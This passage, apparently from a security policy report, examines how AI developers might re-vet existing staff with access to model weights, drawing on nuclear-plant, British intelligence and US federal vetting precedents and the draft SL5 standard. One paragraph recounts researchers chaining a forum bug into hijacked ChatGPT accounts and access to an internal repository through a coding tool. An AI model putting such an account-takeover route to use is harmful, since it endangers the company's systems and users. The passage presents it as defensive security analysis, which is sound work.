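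Positive vetting exposed none of the remaining Cambridge spies, most of whom Soviet intelligence had recruited at or just after university there. Investigators came to suspect John Cairncross, who worked at the Treasury, after finding notes in his handwriting among Burgess's papers. He admitted to an indiscretion and left the civil service in 1952, but did not confess to spying until 1964. Kim Philby, a senior officer in the foreign intelligence service MI6, fell under suspicion because he was close to Burgess and had known that investigators were closing in on Maclean. MI6 made him resign in 1951 but could prove nothing. It later used him again as an informal source while he worked as a journalist in Beirut. A defector's information and an old acquaintance's testimony led MI6 to confront him in January 1963, and he fled to Moscow.

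American vetting of another man helped to expose Anthony Blunt, a Cambridge spy who had left MI5 in 1945. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered Michael Straight, an American whom Blunt had recruited at Cambridge, for an arts post. Straight expected a background check, so he told the FBI about his past, and this provided the lead against Blunt.

These three cases show little about positive vetting, because Blunt and Philby had left their posts before the scheme started and Cairncross was about to leave his. Geoffrey Prime is a better test. He offered himself to Soviet intelligence while serving in the Royal Air Force, then joined GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in 1968. He passed positive vetting on entry and again later. Police caught him in 1982, five years after he left the agency, when they were investigating sexual assaults on girls and his wife told them about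 the spying.

Philby's second career with MI6 shows that a re-vetting programme organised around posts can overlook people who hold no post, such as contractors, advisers and former employees whom an old friend still consults. If an AI developer removes someone's access to the weights and then rehires him as a consultant six months later, it recreates the problem and has worse records of it.

### Exempting existing workers at nuclear plants

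US nuclear plants provide the clearest example of grandfathering. In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, set a national standard for unescorted access to protected parts of a plant. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* describes the standard's three parts. The plant's operator checked a worker's background, including up to five years of employment, credit history, criminal record and at least four references. The worker then took a written personality test or had a clinical evaluation. After that, supervisors watched for drug or alcohol abuse and for changes in behaviour that might signal trouble.

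Workers who had held unescorted access for at least 180 uninterrupted days as of April 25, 1991 kept their access and were exempt from the first two parts, but their supervisors had to watch them like everybody else. They may already have been checked, because a 1986 law required an FBI criminal-records check for such access, and some plants had screened workers under their own programmes.

The industry's draft guidelines had proposed a more generous exemption, covering anyone who held access when a plant's new security plan took effect or at any time in the previous year. The NRC objected that this could exempt workers who had been neither fully screened nor observed for a reasonable period. It settled on a minimum of 180 days' access, so that supervisors would have had time to form a view of the worker. It also limited the exemption to the company where the person was working at the time.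 A developer that feels it must exempt some existing staff should copy both limits.

But this reasoning suits some threats better than others. The NRC was mainly worried about sabotage by an unstable or disaffected worker, whom a good supervisor may notice. Six months of good behaviour is much weaker evidence that someone is not a patient spy.

The exemption lasted in practice until the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed the NRC's view of the threat. In January 2003 it issued orders covering all 103 operating commercial plants, announced in *NRC Orders Nuclear Power Plants to Enhance Facility Access Authorization* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003). Operators had to reinvestigate people who already had access, and workers who withheld consent would lose unescorted access. If 15 per cent of the exempt workers had left each year, one in seven would still have been in post when the orders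 came.

One worker, John Leifhelm, complained to his senator that the new demand might be unconstitutional. In its reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) argued that a reinvestigation was no more intrusive than the background investigation a worker had gone through when first granted access. That is a fair answer to most workers, but not to those whom the 1991 rule had excused from that investigation, because the "reinvestigation" could be their first thorough check. An AI developer should not tell existing staff that it is only updating their vetting records if it has never vetted them.

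A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2006) would have deleted the 1991 exemption as no longer applicable. It would also have required criminal, credit and psychological updates at least every five years, and required operators to withdraw access from anyone whose update was overdue. The final version, the Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), notes that details of the earlier orders remain protected information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exempt workers received a full initial investigation after 2003 or only the shorter repeat investigation. The current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to anyone to whom an operator intends to grant unescorted access.

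The 2006 proposal also reported two failures unrelated to the exemption. Some officials had not acted promptly after learning of a worker's arrest, and some plants had refused a person unescorted access and then admitted them as an escorted visitor. The equivalent of the second failure at an AI developer would be an engineer who fails vetting for access to the weights but stays on the team and watches a colleague's screen.

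### Records that nobody used

The US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, already had access to the information it needed to vet Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who joined in 1980 and worked on anthrax vaccines. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department came to believe that Ivins had acted alone and was preparing to charge him when he died by suicide in July 2008. No court has tested the case against him, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

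A federal court allowed a group of outside specialists, the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, to examine Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. The panel reported that he had a long history of mental disturbance when the institute hired him, and that the Army would have had grounds to refuse him a clearance if it had known. He had stalked people and burgled sorority houses. The panel found that much of the disqualifying information was in his medical records, and that Army personnel could have obtained it before 2001 if they had pursued it.

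After the attacks, Congress required FBI checks on people with access to the most dangerous pathogens, and the military introduced reliability screening for its laboratories. By then Ivins had worked at the institute for more than 20 years. He kept working with anthrax until late 2007, when the institute restricted his access because the FBI suspected him.

The panel's findings need some allowance for hindsight, because the government had already named Ivins as a murderer, and almost any long life contains something that looks sinister in that light. Most people with a psychiatric history never harm anybody, and an employer that treats therapy as a warning sign will mainly teach its staff to avoid therapy. Ivins was also not working as an agent for anyone else.

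The narrower finding about unused records is still persuasive, particularly as the Civil Service Commission had found much the same thing in 1948 and 1949, when its own cabinets held unread information about 40 of the 20,000 people it sampled. An AI developer should check the records it already holds before it commissions new inquiries. Old reference notes, complaints to human resources and closed security tickets often sit with different teams, and nobody may have put one person's records together. Reading them takes little effort, though the company needs a rule about who may see them and how much an old complaint can count.

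### The current US rule

The clearest rule now in force about staff already in post is 5 CFR 1400.204, part of the US regulation *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015). It covers federal jobs whose holders could harm national security, whether or not they see classified information. Agencies had 24 months from July 6, 2015 to reassess every such position. If a position was moved to a higher sensitivity level and needed a deeper investigation, the agency had to start that investigation within 14 working days. It also had to decide whether the person could keep their sensitive duties in the meantime.

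The regulation sorts positions by the damage their holders could do. Its three levels, from lowest to highest, cover "significant or serious" damage, "exceptionally grave" damage and "inestimable" damage. The middle level includes people who run critical infrastructure and people who investigate or adjudicate others. It also includes people with unlimited control over unclassified information, including a private company's, if disclosing that information would do exceptionally grave damage. The rule does not govern AI developers, but an engineer with full control of a frontier model's weights would fit that last description fairly well.

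Incumbents get more lenient treatment than newcomers. An agency may not appoint someone to a top-level position before the required investigation, even in an emergency. But a person already in the job when it moves up to that level may stay while the investigation runs, if the agency judges this consistent with national security. This section of the rule gives no test for that judgement, but it does require the agency to make one. In an organisation with no stated policy, existing staff usually keep their posts and all their access by default.

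The section sets a 14-day limit for starting an investigation but no limit for finishing one. An agency could meet that limit and still have people in sensitive jobs for a year or more with their cases open. By 2018 the government's main investigating bureau had a backlog of around 700,000 cases of all kinds.

A company could adapt the timing, however. If an AI developer can start 25 investigations a week and classifies 300 roles as top-tier on the same day, it will need 12 weeks to begin them all. If it classifies about 70 roles at a time, it can start each batch within 14 working days. The federal rule allows this staging because the 14 days start separately for each position. Managers may ask for their own teams to go in the last batch, so someone outside those teams should set the order.

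The Federal Register (2015) summarises 29 comments on the two drafts of the rule, of which 24 opposed it and three supported it. One agency wanted to wait until each person's next scheduled reinvestigation, which would have spread the cost over five years. Another wanted 36 months to reassess its positions. The two offices responsible, the Office of Personnel Management and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, kept the 24-month period but let agencies ask for extensions. They had not estimated the cost of the investigations, and replied that agencies should already be budgeting for them.

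Waiting for the next reinvestigation may save money for low-risk roles. For the riskiest roles, it would have left some people unexamined at the new level for almost five years, and the order would have depended on the dates of earlier investigations rather than on risk. It would not work for an AI developer whose staff have never been investigated, because they have no reinvestigation due.

Unions and public-interest groups feared instead that a manager could reclassify the job of a whistleblower or other awkward employee to open an investigation into her. The two offices called this speculative and pointed out that agency heads had no more power to classify jobs than before. An employee who received an adverse decision would hear the reasons and could respond, but the rule deliberately gave her no right to contest the classification of her job. It seems a mistake for a company to copy this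 restriction. Contract staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory fought their own late background checks as far as the Supreme Court. An engineer who argues that her role does not really involve the model weights may be right, and letting her make that case is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

The rule also requires repeat investigations at least every five years for sensitive jobs that do not need a clearance. A separate continuous evaluation programme, which relies on automated record checks, covers people with access to classified information. A company that vets its existing staff only once will have out-of-date files again by the early 2030s.

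The three approaches compare as follows.

| | Exempt existing staff | Re-vet everybody | Re-vet by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main precedents | US nuclear plants, 1991 | US loyalty programme, 1947 | British positive vetting, 1952; 5 CFR 1400.204, 2015 |
| Who gets the new check | Newcomers and people with under 180 days' access | Everyone, but existing staff got a lighter version | Holders of listed posts, however long they have served |
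| Access in the meantime | Kept, with supervisors watching | Usually kept | Kept or suspended, as the organisation decides |
| Spies exposed among existing staff | Not designed to look for them | None through dismissals, according to Ferrell | None of the Cambridge spies |
| Cost to staff | Low at first, with resentment if the exemption ends | Fear well beyond the people dismissed | Falls mainly on senior and technical staff |
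| Most likely failure | The people with the longest access go unchecked for years | Thin checks, large backlogs and misleading totals | Managers leave sensitive jobs off the list |
| Best use at an AI developer | Low-access roles, for a fixed period | A cheap search of records the company already holds | Full investigations of people who control weights, permissions or vetting |

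## Choosing whom to re-vet first and what access they keep meanwhile

A company that re-vets staff by position, as Britain did from 1952, has to know which positions matter. The organisation chart is little help, because people pick up access over the years that their job titles don't show. The company has to start with what an outsider would want and identify who can reach it. It then sorts roles into access tiers and removes the access that nobody needs before queuing people for vetting.

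### Finding who can reach what

Model weights are the obvious first entry on a list of sensitive assets. They are easy to list because they are files, and the company should know where it keeps them. Knowledge of how to build the models is harder to list. RAND, a US research organisation, calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and says it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a chat service, though the company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

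Unreleased models belong on the list too, since an employee who can only query one may still get valuable answers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that developers log both what people ask internal models and the models' answers, because a log of opened files would miss information a model generates on request. The systems that protect everything else, such as the permission system, the logs and the vetting files, also belong on the list. Some entries will look trivial, such as executives' travel plans, which few companies would have thought to list. In the OpenAI recording case, the accused engineer used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing that AsiaOne describes.

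The company then has to find everyone who can reach each asset, including people who are not supposed to. Suppose the official list for the weights has 70 names. Another 25 administrators can add themselves to it. A further 45 engineers can edit programs that run automatically with access to the weights, so any of them could make a program copy the files. Another 160 people still have access through groups set up for projects that ended years ago. In total, 300 people can reach the weights, more than four times the number on the official list. The company should also look for people who can gain access through someone already found, for example by resetting an administrator's password, and repeat the search until it adds no new names.

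Staff can also reach company systems through AI tools connected to their accounts. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, reached the repository through one employee's coding tool, proposed a single harmless change and stopped. An insider, who already has an account, would not have needed the bug. A company re-vetting its staff should record what each account and connected tool can read, and separately what it can change or approve, because the two permissions allow different kinds of damage.

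### Sorting roles into tiers

A company should sort staff into tiers by the harm they could do with their access. An article in Just Security suggests a rough scale. Most staff need only basic screening against government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, need a closer look at their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need the most rigorous scrutiny. The article is about foreign employees, but a company should apply the scale to everyone, since the spies Ana Montes and John Walker were both American citizens.

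*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft numbered version 0.1, sets out a more detailed scheme. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024, and means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The draft's acknowledgments list the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic among its contributors, which doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

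The draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. People at levels 1 and 2 sign a non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. From level 3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from level 4 they must give notice of travel. Level 5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves and special rules for handling weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form, and investigators conduct interviews for levels 4 and 5.

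The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Both intervals are much shorter than the five years that the US government allows for sensitive jobs that need no clearance. The five-month difference between the levels also seems small, given how much more harm a custodian of the weights could do than someone with only a company email account.

The draft sets even stricter rules for physical access to "Red Zones", the hardened areas that hold protected systems. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone below level 5, even someone at level 4, needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Any operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian.

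If a company applied these rules to unvetted staff, nobody would be at level 5 on the first day, so nobody could escort anyone. The company would have to vet a founding group before the rules took effect. Keeping two people in one area around the clock takes 336 hours of attendance a week, or about nine people working 40-hour weeks, not counting holidays. The draft also puts every terminal of the secure network inside a Red Zone. Taken literally, this requires every researcher who uses the network to reach level 5 or work beside an escort, so the number of people at level 5 could grow far beyond a few custodians.

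The draft's personnel section has no separate rule for staff who already have access when a company adopts it. It requires screening before a person gets access, which is too late for these staff, and new screening when someone moves to a higher-level role, which doesn't cover an engineer who stays in her current one. The closest fit is a clause on provisional access, which requires "compensating controls" while vetting is under way. The draft leaves those controls, the full definitions of the levels and the awkward cases to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025. A developer should look there for a transition rule and write its own if it finds none. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a reworded version of the screening rule, also lacks a transition rule and describes vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research".

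### Removing access before vetting anyone

Cutting access comes before vetting because it is fast and doesn't single anyone out. The company can remove a permission from a whole team in an afternoon, whereas a background investigation takes weeks and examines one person. An engineer has no reason to think anyone suspects her when her whole team loses a permission it hasn't used for months.

The cut in access also hinders agents whom vetting misses, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) singles out foreign agents as difficult to catch. After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

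*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, gives some further support. Enhanced background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and were not among the ten most important security measures. The ten most important did include protected computing, which shields the weights while a model runs, and tamper-resistant hardware to hold them, both of which limit what anyone can do with the weights. The panel was small, and some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, so I would not rely on the exact ranks.

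In practice, the company checks its logs to see who has used each permission and removes the ones that nobody has used. The logs have to cover a long enough period to include infrequent tasks. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends keeping entry logs for computing facilities for 90 days, and a task that somebody does twice a year could easily fall outside that window. A quick way to get access back, within a day if possible, will settle most complaints. Before removing anything, the company should save a dated copy of the old permissions, because it will need them later to work out what people could have reached. It should also remove the permissions before it announces the vetting programme, since advance notice would give an agent time to use the access he is about to lose.

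Many people need to use a model but don't need access to its weight files. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes controlled interfaces to the weights that limit how fast data can leave and prevent any one insider from altering the weights alone. If the weights fill a terabyte and the interface lets out a gigabyte a day, a thief would need nearly three years to copy them.

The company can also cut access too far. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, put off talented recruits and create single points of failure. Leaving a system with only one administrator reduces the number of potential spies, but the company then depends on that person being both available and trustworthy.

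### Working the queue

Suppose the company cuts the number of people with access to the weights from 300 to the 40 who need it. These 40 are group A. The other 260 move down to the next tier, group B, which then has 300 people. Group C is another 1,000 staff with ordinary access. The company can do 30 units of vetting work a week, which is what a dozen investigators could manage if each unit took one investigator two days.

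Each person also gets a harm weight, a rough score for the damage they could do in a week of unvetted access. The weights here are illustrative, and nobody has measured real ones. To compare two vetting orders, the company multiplies each person's wait in weeks by their harm weight, adds up the results for each order, and prefers the one with the lower total.

| Group | People | Harm weight | Units of work each | Weight ÷ work | Average wait, A first | Average wait, C first |
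|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 3 | 33.3 | 2 weeks | 38.7 weeks |
| B | 300 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 14 weeks | 26.7 weeks |
| C | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 32.3 weeks | 8.3 weeks |

Vetting in the order A, B, C gives a total of about 82,000 harm-weighted person-weeks, which is better than the roughly 243,000 from the reverse order. Both orders take about 41 weeks and the same amount of work.

The best order is from highest to lowest weight divided by work, a rule that Wayne Smith published in 1956 for scheduling production. Suppose two employees, Ann and Ben, are next in line. If Ann goes first, Ben waits while she is investigated, and the weighted delay is his weight times her work. If Ben goes first, it is her weight times his work. Ann should therefore go first if her ratio of weight to work is higher than Ben's.

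The order is not very sensitive to the exact weights. Group A stays first as long as its weight is above 15, and group B stays ahead of group C as long as its weight is above 4. But the company should apply the rule to groups, using the typical work for each tier. If it applied the rule person by person, a custodian of the model weights who had lived in five countries and needed 30 units of work would score 3.3 and fall behind all of group B. It could also push back someone whose investigation was slow because somebody had deliberately delayed it.

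In this example, cutting access and then vetting in the worst order is better than vetting in the best order without cutting access. If the company had let all 300 people keep access to the weights, the total would have been about 504,000 even with the best vetting order.

Vetting group C first is the wrong order, but it looks better in a progress report. The average employee waits 13 weeks, compared with 27 if group A goes first. After 17 weeks the company could announce that it had vetted three quarters of its staff, even though none of those people could reach the weights. Managers who report the number of completed cases will be tempted to do the easy ones first. They should instead report the share of top-tier access that vetted people hold.

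Some delays take up no investigator time, such as waiting six weeks for a foreign university to confirm a degree, so the company can send those requests for groups A and B on the first day. Saving this time matters more if the company wants to tighten security quickly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the goal behind the SL5 draft is for US developers to be able to reach that level within three to six months of choosing to. Groups A and B take 24 weeks in the example, which only just fits within six months. If the company vetted the groups in reverse order, it would not start on group A until week 37.

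### What people can do while they wait

Interim access is the access a person keeps while their vetting is unfinished. The company has four main options.

| Interim access | What the person can do | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Work as before | Gives no protection | The lowest tier |
| Paired | Take sensitive actions only with a second person's approval | The second person may approve without looking | People who handle weights or permissions |
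| Read-only | Look at things without changing them | Does not stop copying | Training code and logs, where sabotage is the main fear |
| Suspended | Nothing on the sensitive system | Stops the work, and colleagues notice | Work that can wait, or a specific concern about the person |

Read-only access stops an insider from planting a flaw in the training code, but it doesn't stop them from stealing the weights, because copying the weights only requires reading them. A more useful restriction for weights is an interface that lets people run the model without opening the files.

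Paired access is two-person control applied to people whose vetting is unfinished. It suits group A because their work cannot stop and they will wait only about four weeks. In the first week, though, every pair is two unvetted people, and a spy might be paired with a friend he recruited. The company should therefore assign partners by rota and use the first ten people it clears as partners for the rest. The second person also has to understand what he is approving, and an engineer who gets 40 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

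Suspension gives the most protection while it lasts, but it is a poor default for people the company knows nothing bad about. Sometimes it is compulsory. Just Security notes that a company must keep an employee who needs an export licence for controlled work away from that work while the application is pending. A suspension can also come without warning. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and the department did not lift the controls until June 30. A developer should work out beforehand which jobs would stop if a large group lost access overnight, and who could take them over.

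Interim safeguards can distort the order of re-vetting. If pairing cut the harm from group A by 90 per cent, the group's weight would fall from 100 to 10, and the formula would place it behind group B. The company should instead set the order by the access people would have without safeguards, because pairing is tiresome and people find ways around it after a few months.

### Founders, irreplaceable engineers and executives

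A founder may still have an administrator's password from the company's early days. The simplest remedy is to revoke it, since a chief executive rarely needs to copy model weights personally. But the founder can still tell somebody else to copy them. Two-person control therefore has to cover executives' instructions, so that no single executive can order an export of the weights or approve an exception to the rules. The founder should also be vetted in the first week. Investigators from outside the company should do the vetting and independent directors should decide the case, because nobody who works for the founder can do either job credibly.

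If only one engineer can restart a failed training run, the company can't suspend her or let her take time off. Pairing her with a colleague who watches her work helps with both problems if he also learns the job. For emergencies, the company can keep a sealed credential that lets her act alone and alerts the security team as soon as she uses it. The company should put her at the front of the queue for re-vetting, because until then it relies on a safeguard that she could probably get around.

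Executives who claim an exemption usually say that they are too busy, or that everyone has known them for years. Kim Philby's colleagues in British intelligence had also known him for years while he was spying for the Soviet Union. Executives who are too busy to fill in the form can keep their jobs and go without the access until they have time. Some large companies already restrict senior people in other ways. Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This rule covers entry to a building rather than vetting, but it shows that a company can refuse access to its senior people and still function.

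### Signs that the programme is failing

Waivers are the first thing to check. A company will need some, for example for an engineer in the middle of a training run, but each should have an end date after which access stops automatically. Someone who did not approve the original waiver should decide whether to renew it. If the company's list contains waivers from last year, it has in effect brought back grandfathering. Using the risk weights above, one waiver in group A leaves as much risk in place as a hundred in group C.

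Tiers that follow seniority are another bad sign. Senior people often belong in the top tier, but so does a storage administrator two years out of university. An outsider can ask how many junior staff are in the top tier. If there are none, the company probably based the tiers on its organisation chart.

The first round of vetting can also take longer than the interval between screenings. If the company in the example had half the capacity, 15 units a week, the first round would take 81 weeks. Under the SL5 draft, people at the lowest level are due again after 78 weeks, and custodians of the weights after about 56. If each repeat took as much work as the first screening, and groups B and C were both rescreened only every 78 weeks, repeats alone would need about 16 units a week. The backlog would then never clear, even if the company stopped hiring. Repeats should take less work than that,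 but new staff need vetting too. A company in this position has to hire more investigators, reduce the number of people with sensitive access, or admit that it cannot keep to its announced interval.

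## What a late investigation can and cannot find

The US government's security clearance procedure is a sensible model for investigating employees, because it is public and AI developers are now hiring former officials who know it. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the procedure for applicants. The applicant fills in a questionnaire, the agency runs some quick database checks, an investigator verifies her answers and interviews people who know her, and an adjudicator reads the file and decides. For a clearance, the questionnaire is Standard Form 86 (SF-86), and the adjudicator follows Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), a set of national guidelines from 2017.

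In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86" for companies, modeled on the government form but limited to sources that a private employer can lawfully use. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that developers may need government help against the most capable states.

The same steps produce different evidence about someone who already works at the company. The subject might be the engineer who joined when the company had sixty employees and now looks after part of the storage for the model weights.

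### The disclosure form

An SF-86 is more than 100 pages long. The applicant lists where she has lived and worked for the past ten years, her relatives, and several people who know her well. The questions about foreign travel, close foreign contacts, debts and drug use mostly cover the past seven years.

The form gives investigators a list of things to verify and puts the employee's account on record. If she is an agent, she has to either disclose an incriminating contact or leave him out, and it is much easier to prove that she left out a trip to Vienna than that she spied there.

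Honest people leave things out too. An engineer who goes to several conferences a year could have 40 foreign trips to remember. SEAD 4 treats a deliberate omission as serious, but a person who corrects one promptly, before anyone confronts her, gets credit for it. A company can offer the same chance to correct omissions by letting staff amend the form until the interview.

The company has no earlier vetting file to compare with the engineer's form, but as far as privacy law allows, it can use the CV she sent four years ago, her expense claims, her leave dates and her login locations as a rough substitute. If she took two weeks' leave in February and her laptop connected from Dubai during that time, the travel section should include Dubai. The company has no leave or login records for an applicant.

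The seven-year limit helps an agent who waits. Someone who met her recruiter in 2018, and has had no foreign contact she must declare since, could fill in the form truthfully in 2026 without mentioning the recruiter. A company writing its own form should ask about a person's whole time at the company and a few years before it.

### Identity, money and foreign ties

Investigators start by confirming identity. US agencies take fingerprints for many posts and search law-enforcement databases that a company can't. The company can still contact universities and former employers directly, using contact details it found independently. With existing staff, the company's own records can mislead the investigator. An impostor hired four years ago has four years of genuine payslips in the false name, and a bank or landlord may have accepted them as proof of who he is. The investigator therefore has to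 confirm his history from before he joined.

Financial checks look for debts that could make someone desperate and for money she can't explain. Both are harder to interpret at an AI developer. An engineer with $5 million in shares is unlikely to sell secrets to pay off a credit card, and a $50,000 payment would be hard to spot among the proceeds of her share sales. In any case, most of the recent American spies in Herbig's data took no money.

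Foreign ties are likely to be the most common finding and the least informative, because many AI researchers have parents, friends and former classmates abroad, and nearly all of these ties are harmless. US agencies may search federal records on an applicant's spouse, live-in partner and immediate family, according to the form's instructions reproduced in *Understanding The Investigative Process*. A company cannot search those records, and in some countries it can check almost nothing. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and overseas offices as an open question. If investigators could not check records in an employee's home country, the adjudicator should treat the gap as missing information and not count it for or against the employee.

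A careful agent can also use the time before vetting to make himself look less suspicious. He can close a suspicious bank account, stop visiting people who would raise concerns, and build up several years of ordinary life, so a late investigation may well find less than a check at hire would have.

### Interviews

The investigator then interviews the engineer, mainly to confirm her answers and clear up discrepancies. He also interviews people who know her. Both kinds of interview take a long time, so the SL5 draft reasonably reserves them for its two highest levels.

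Colleagues who have worked with an employee for four years have seen her under pressure, and may know that she keeps asking for access she doesn't need or that she is furious about a lost promotion. In guidance that the SL5 draft reproduces, the US standards body NIST claims "compelling evidence" that long-running grievances and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. But a grievance is a better sign that someone is about to leave with files than that they are a spy with a competent handler.

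Colleagues protect each other. They like the employee being vetted, they don't want her to lose her job over a remark, and one of them may have referred her. The investigator will learn more by asking them factual questions, such as which systems she has asked to join, than by asking whether they trust her. He should also find people she did not name, including some former employees, who have less at stake.

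Vetting questions need limits, because staff who expect to be asked their opinion of the chief executive will be less frank about a suspicious approach at a conference. In 1985 a British MP, Tam Dalyell, asked Margaret Thatcher in Parliament why vetting officers had questioned staff at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, about their attitudes to her (Hansard 1985).

### Adjudication

SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines, including foreign influence, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct, outside activities and the handling of protected information. Each one describes conduct that raises a concern and circumstances that reduce it. Suppose the engineer owes $40,000. If she borrowed it for her mother's medical treatment and is repaying it on schedule, the adjudicator can reasonably set the debt aside, but if she can't say where the money went, the concern remains. The adjudicator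 then weighs the whole person, including how long ago the conduct took place, how old she was at the time, and whether somebody could use it to pressure her.

The guidelines leave room for judgement, and Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another would not. They also require the adjudicator to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. That rule is tolerable for applicants, who are only refused a new job. Applying it strictly to existing staff would repeat Truman's 1951 change, which made a reasonable doubt enough to dismiss someone. A company could instead resolve doubts by reducing access, and keep the rule for the few roles with control of the weights.

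SEAD 4 was designed to help adjudicators decide whether the known facts about a person are an acceptable risk, not to identify spies. If the investigator has found no troubling facts, even the most careful adjudicator will approve a spy.

### Geoffrey Prime's clean record

The case of Geoffrey Prime, who spied for the Soviet Union inside GCHQ, is about as good a test of late investigation as the public record offers. The Royal Air Force first cleared him in 1966, before he offered himself to Soviet intelligence in 1968. Investigators reviewed him in 1968, 1973, 1974 and 1976, each time when he was already an agent, and none of the reviews cast doubt on him.

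After he was convicted in 1982, the Security Commission, a panel that examined British security failures, looked at each of his reviews. According to Thatcher's summary of its report (Hansard, 1983), the investigators had followed the procedure properly but it had failed to detect him. The table combines the commission's findings with what later came out about his meetings and payments.

| Check | What there was to find | Why it failed |
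|---|---|---|
| First clearance, 1966 | Probably nothing | He had not yet volunteered |
| Referee, 1973 | She knew he had confessed to spying | She told the investigator she had no reason to doubt him |
| Wife, from 1973 | He had confessed to her | Nobody interviewed her in the later reviews |
| Health | A psychiatrist he saw in November 1972 doubted his stability | He broke the rules by not reporting the visit, and GCHQ had no other way to learn of it |
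| Travel | He met Soviet officers in Vienna, Rome and Cyprus | The trips could pass for holidays |
| Money | Known payments of a few hundred pounds at a time while he worked at GCHQ | Such sums hardly show in a household's finances |

Prime nominated the referee, a Miss Barsby. She was a close friend of his wife, who had told her about the confession. The investigator seems to have asked her all the relevant questions, and the commission saw no reason for him to have suspected she was lying. It concluded that an honest answer could have ended the spying in 1973. Prime kept supplying secrets until November 1981, four years after he left the agency.

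His wife might have been a better witness, particularly at the 1976 review, by which time the couple had divorced. US standards for the deepest investigations have long called for interviews with recent former spouses. An AI developer will rarely want to conduct such interviews, and its staff would hate them, but the case suggests that the people who live with an agent are more likely to know about the spying than colleagues are.

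The commission recommended that investigators interview independent witnesses as well as the referees a person had named. In Thatcher's summary, this proposal covered applicants to the intelligence agencies, but the critical interview took place in a review of someone already on the staff. The government later reported changes to vetting at GCHQ in line with the recommendations. A company that adopts the proposal on independent witnesses should extend it to existing staff, because they have had longer to choose friendly referees.

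The commission also criticised GCHQ's control of photocopiers and its infrequent spot checks on documents. It thought tighter controls probably would not have exposed Prime but might have limited what he took. The same reasoning supports shortening an AI developer's access lists before vetting anyone.

The commission thought the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, was the only measure that could with any confidence have protected GCHQ from Prime. It reasoned that a test would have either deterred him from applying or exposed him. That confidence looks misplaced, since Ana Montes and Larry Wu-tai Chin both passed polygraph tests while spying. The deterrence argument is better, because Prime applied to GCHQ at Soviet urging, but it is too late to deter existing employees from applying. Even the commission wanted independent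 confirmation of an adverse result before anyone lost a clearance over it.

### Why most flags are false

US law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, so few AI developers will have to decide whether to use them. Polygraph research is still useful because it is the best study of what happens when an organisation tests thousands of honest people to find a few spies.

The main source is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the US Department of Energy commissioned. It includes an example in which ten of 10,000 employees are spies. The polygraph test in the example has an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a liar will get a more suspicious score than a truthful person nine times out of ten. This is better than the council's panel thought real screening could achieve.

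The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a score must be to count as a failure. If mildly suspicious scores count, eight of the ten spies fail, but so do 1,598 innocent people. If only highly suspicious scores count, just 39 innocent people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because honest employees outnumber spies by 999 to one.

A developer with 3,000 staff and three agents has the same proportion of agents, one in 1,000, which is the highest rate considered earlier. The sensitive setting catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 16 per cent of everyone else. On average, it would flag 2.4 of the three agents and about 480 innocent people, so about one flag in 200 would be right. If the rate of agents were one in 5,000, about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

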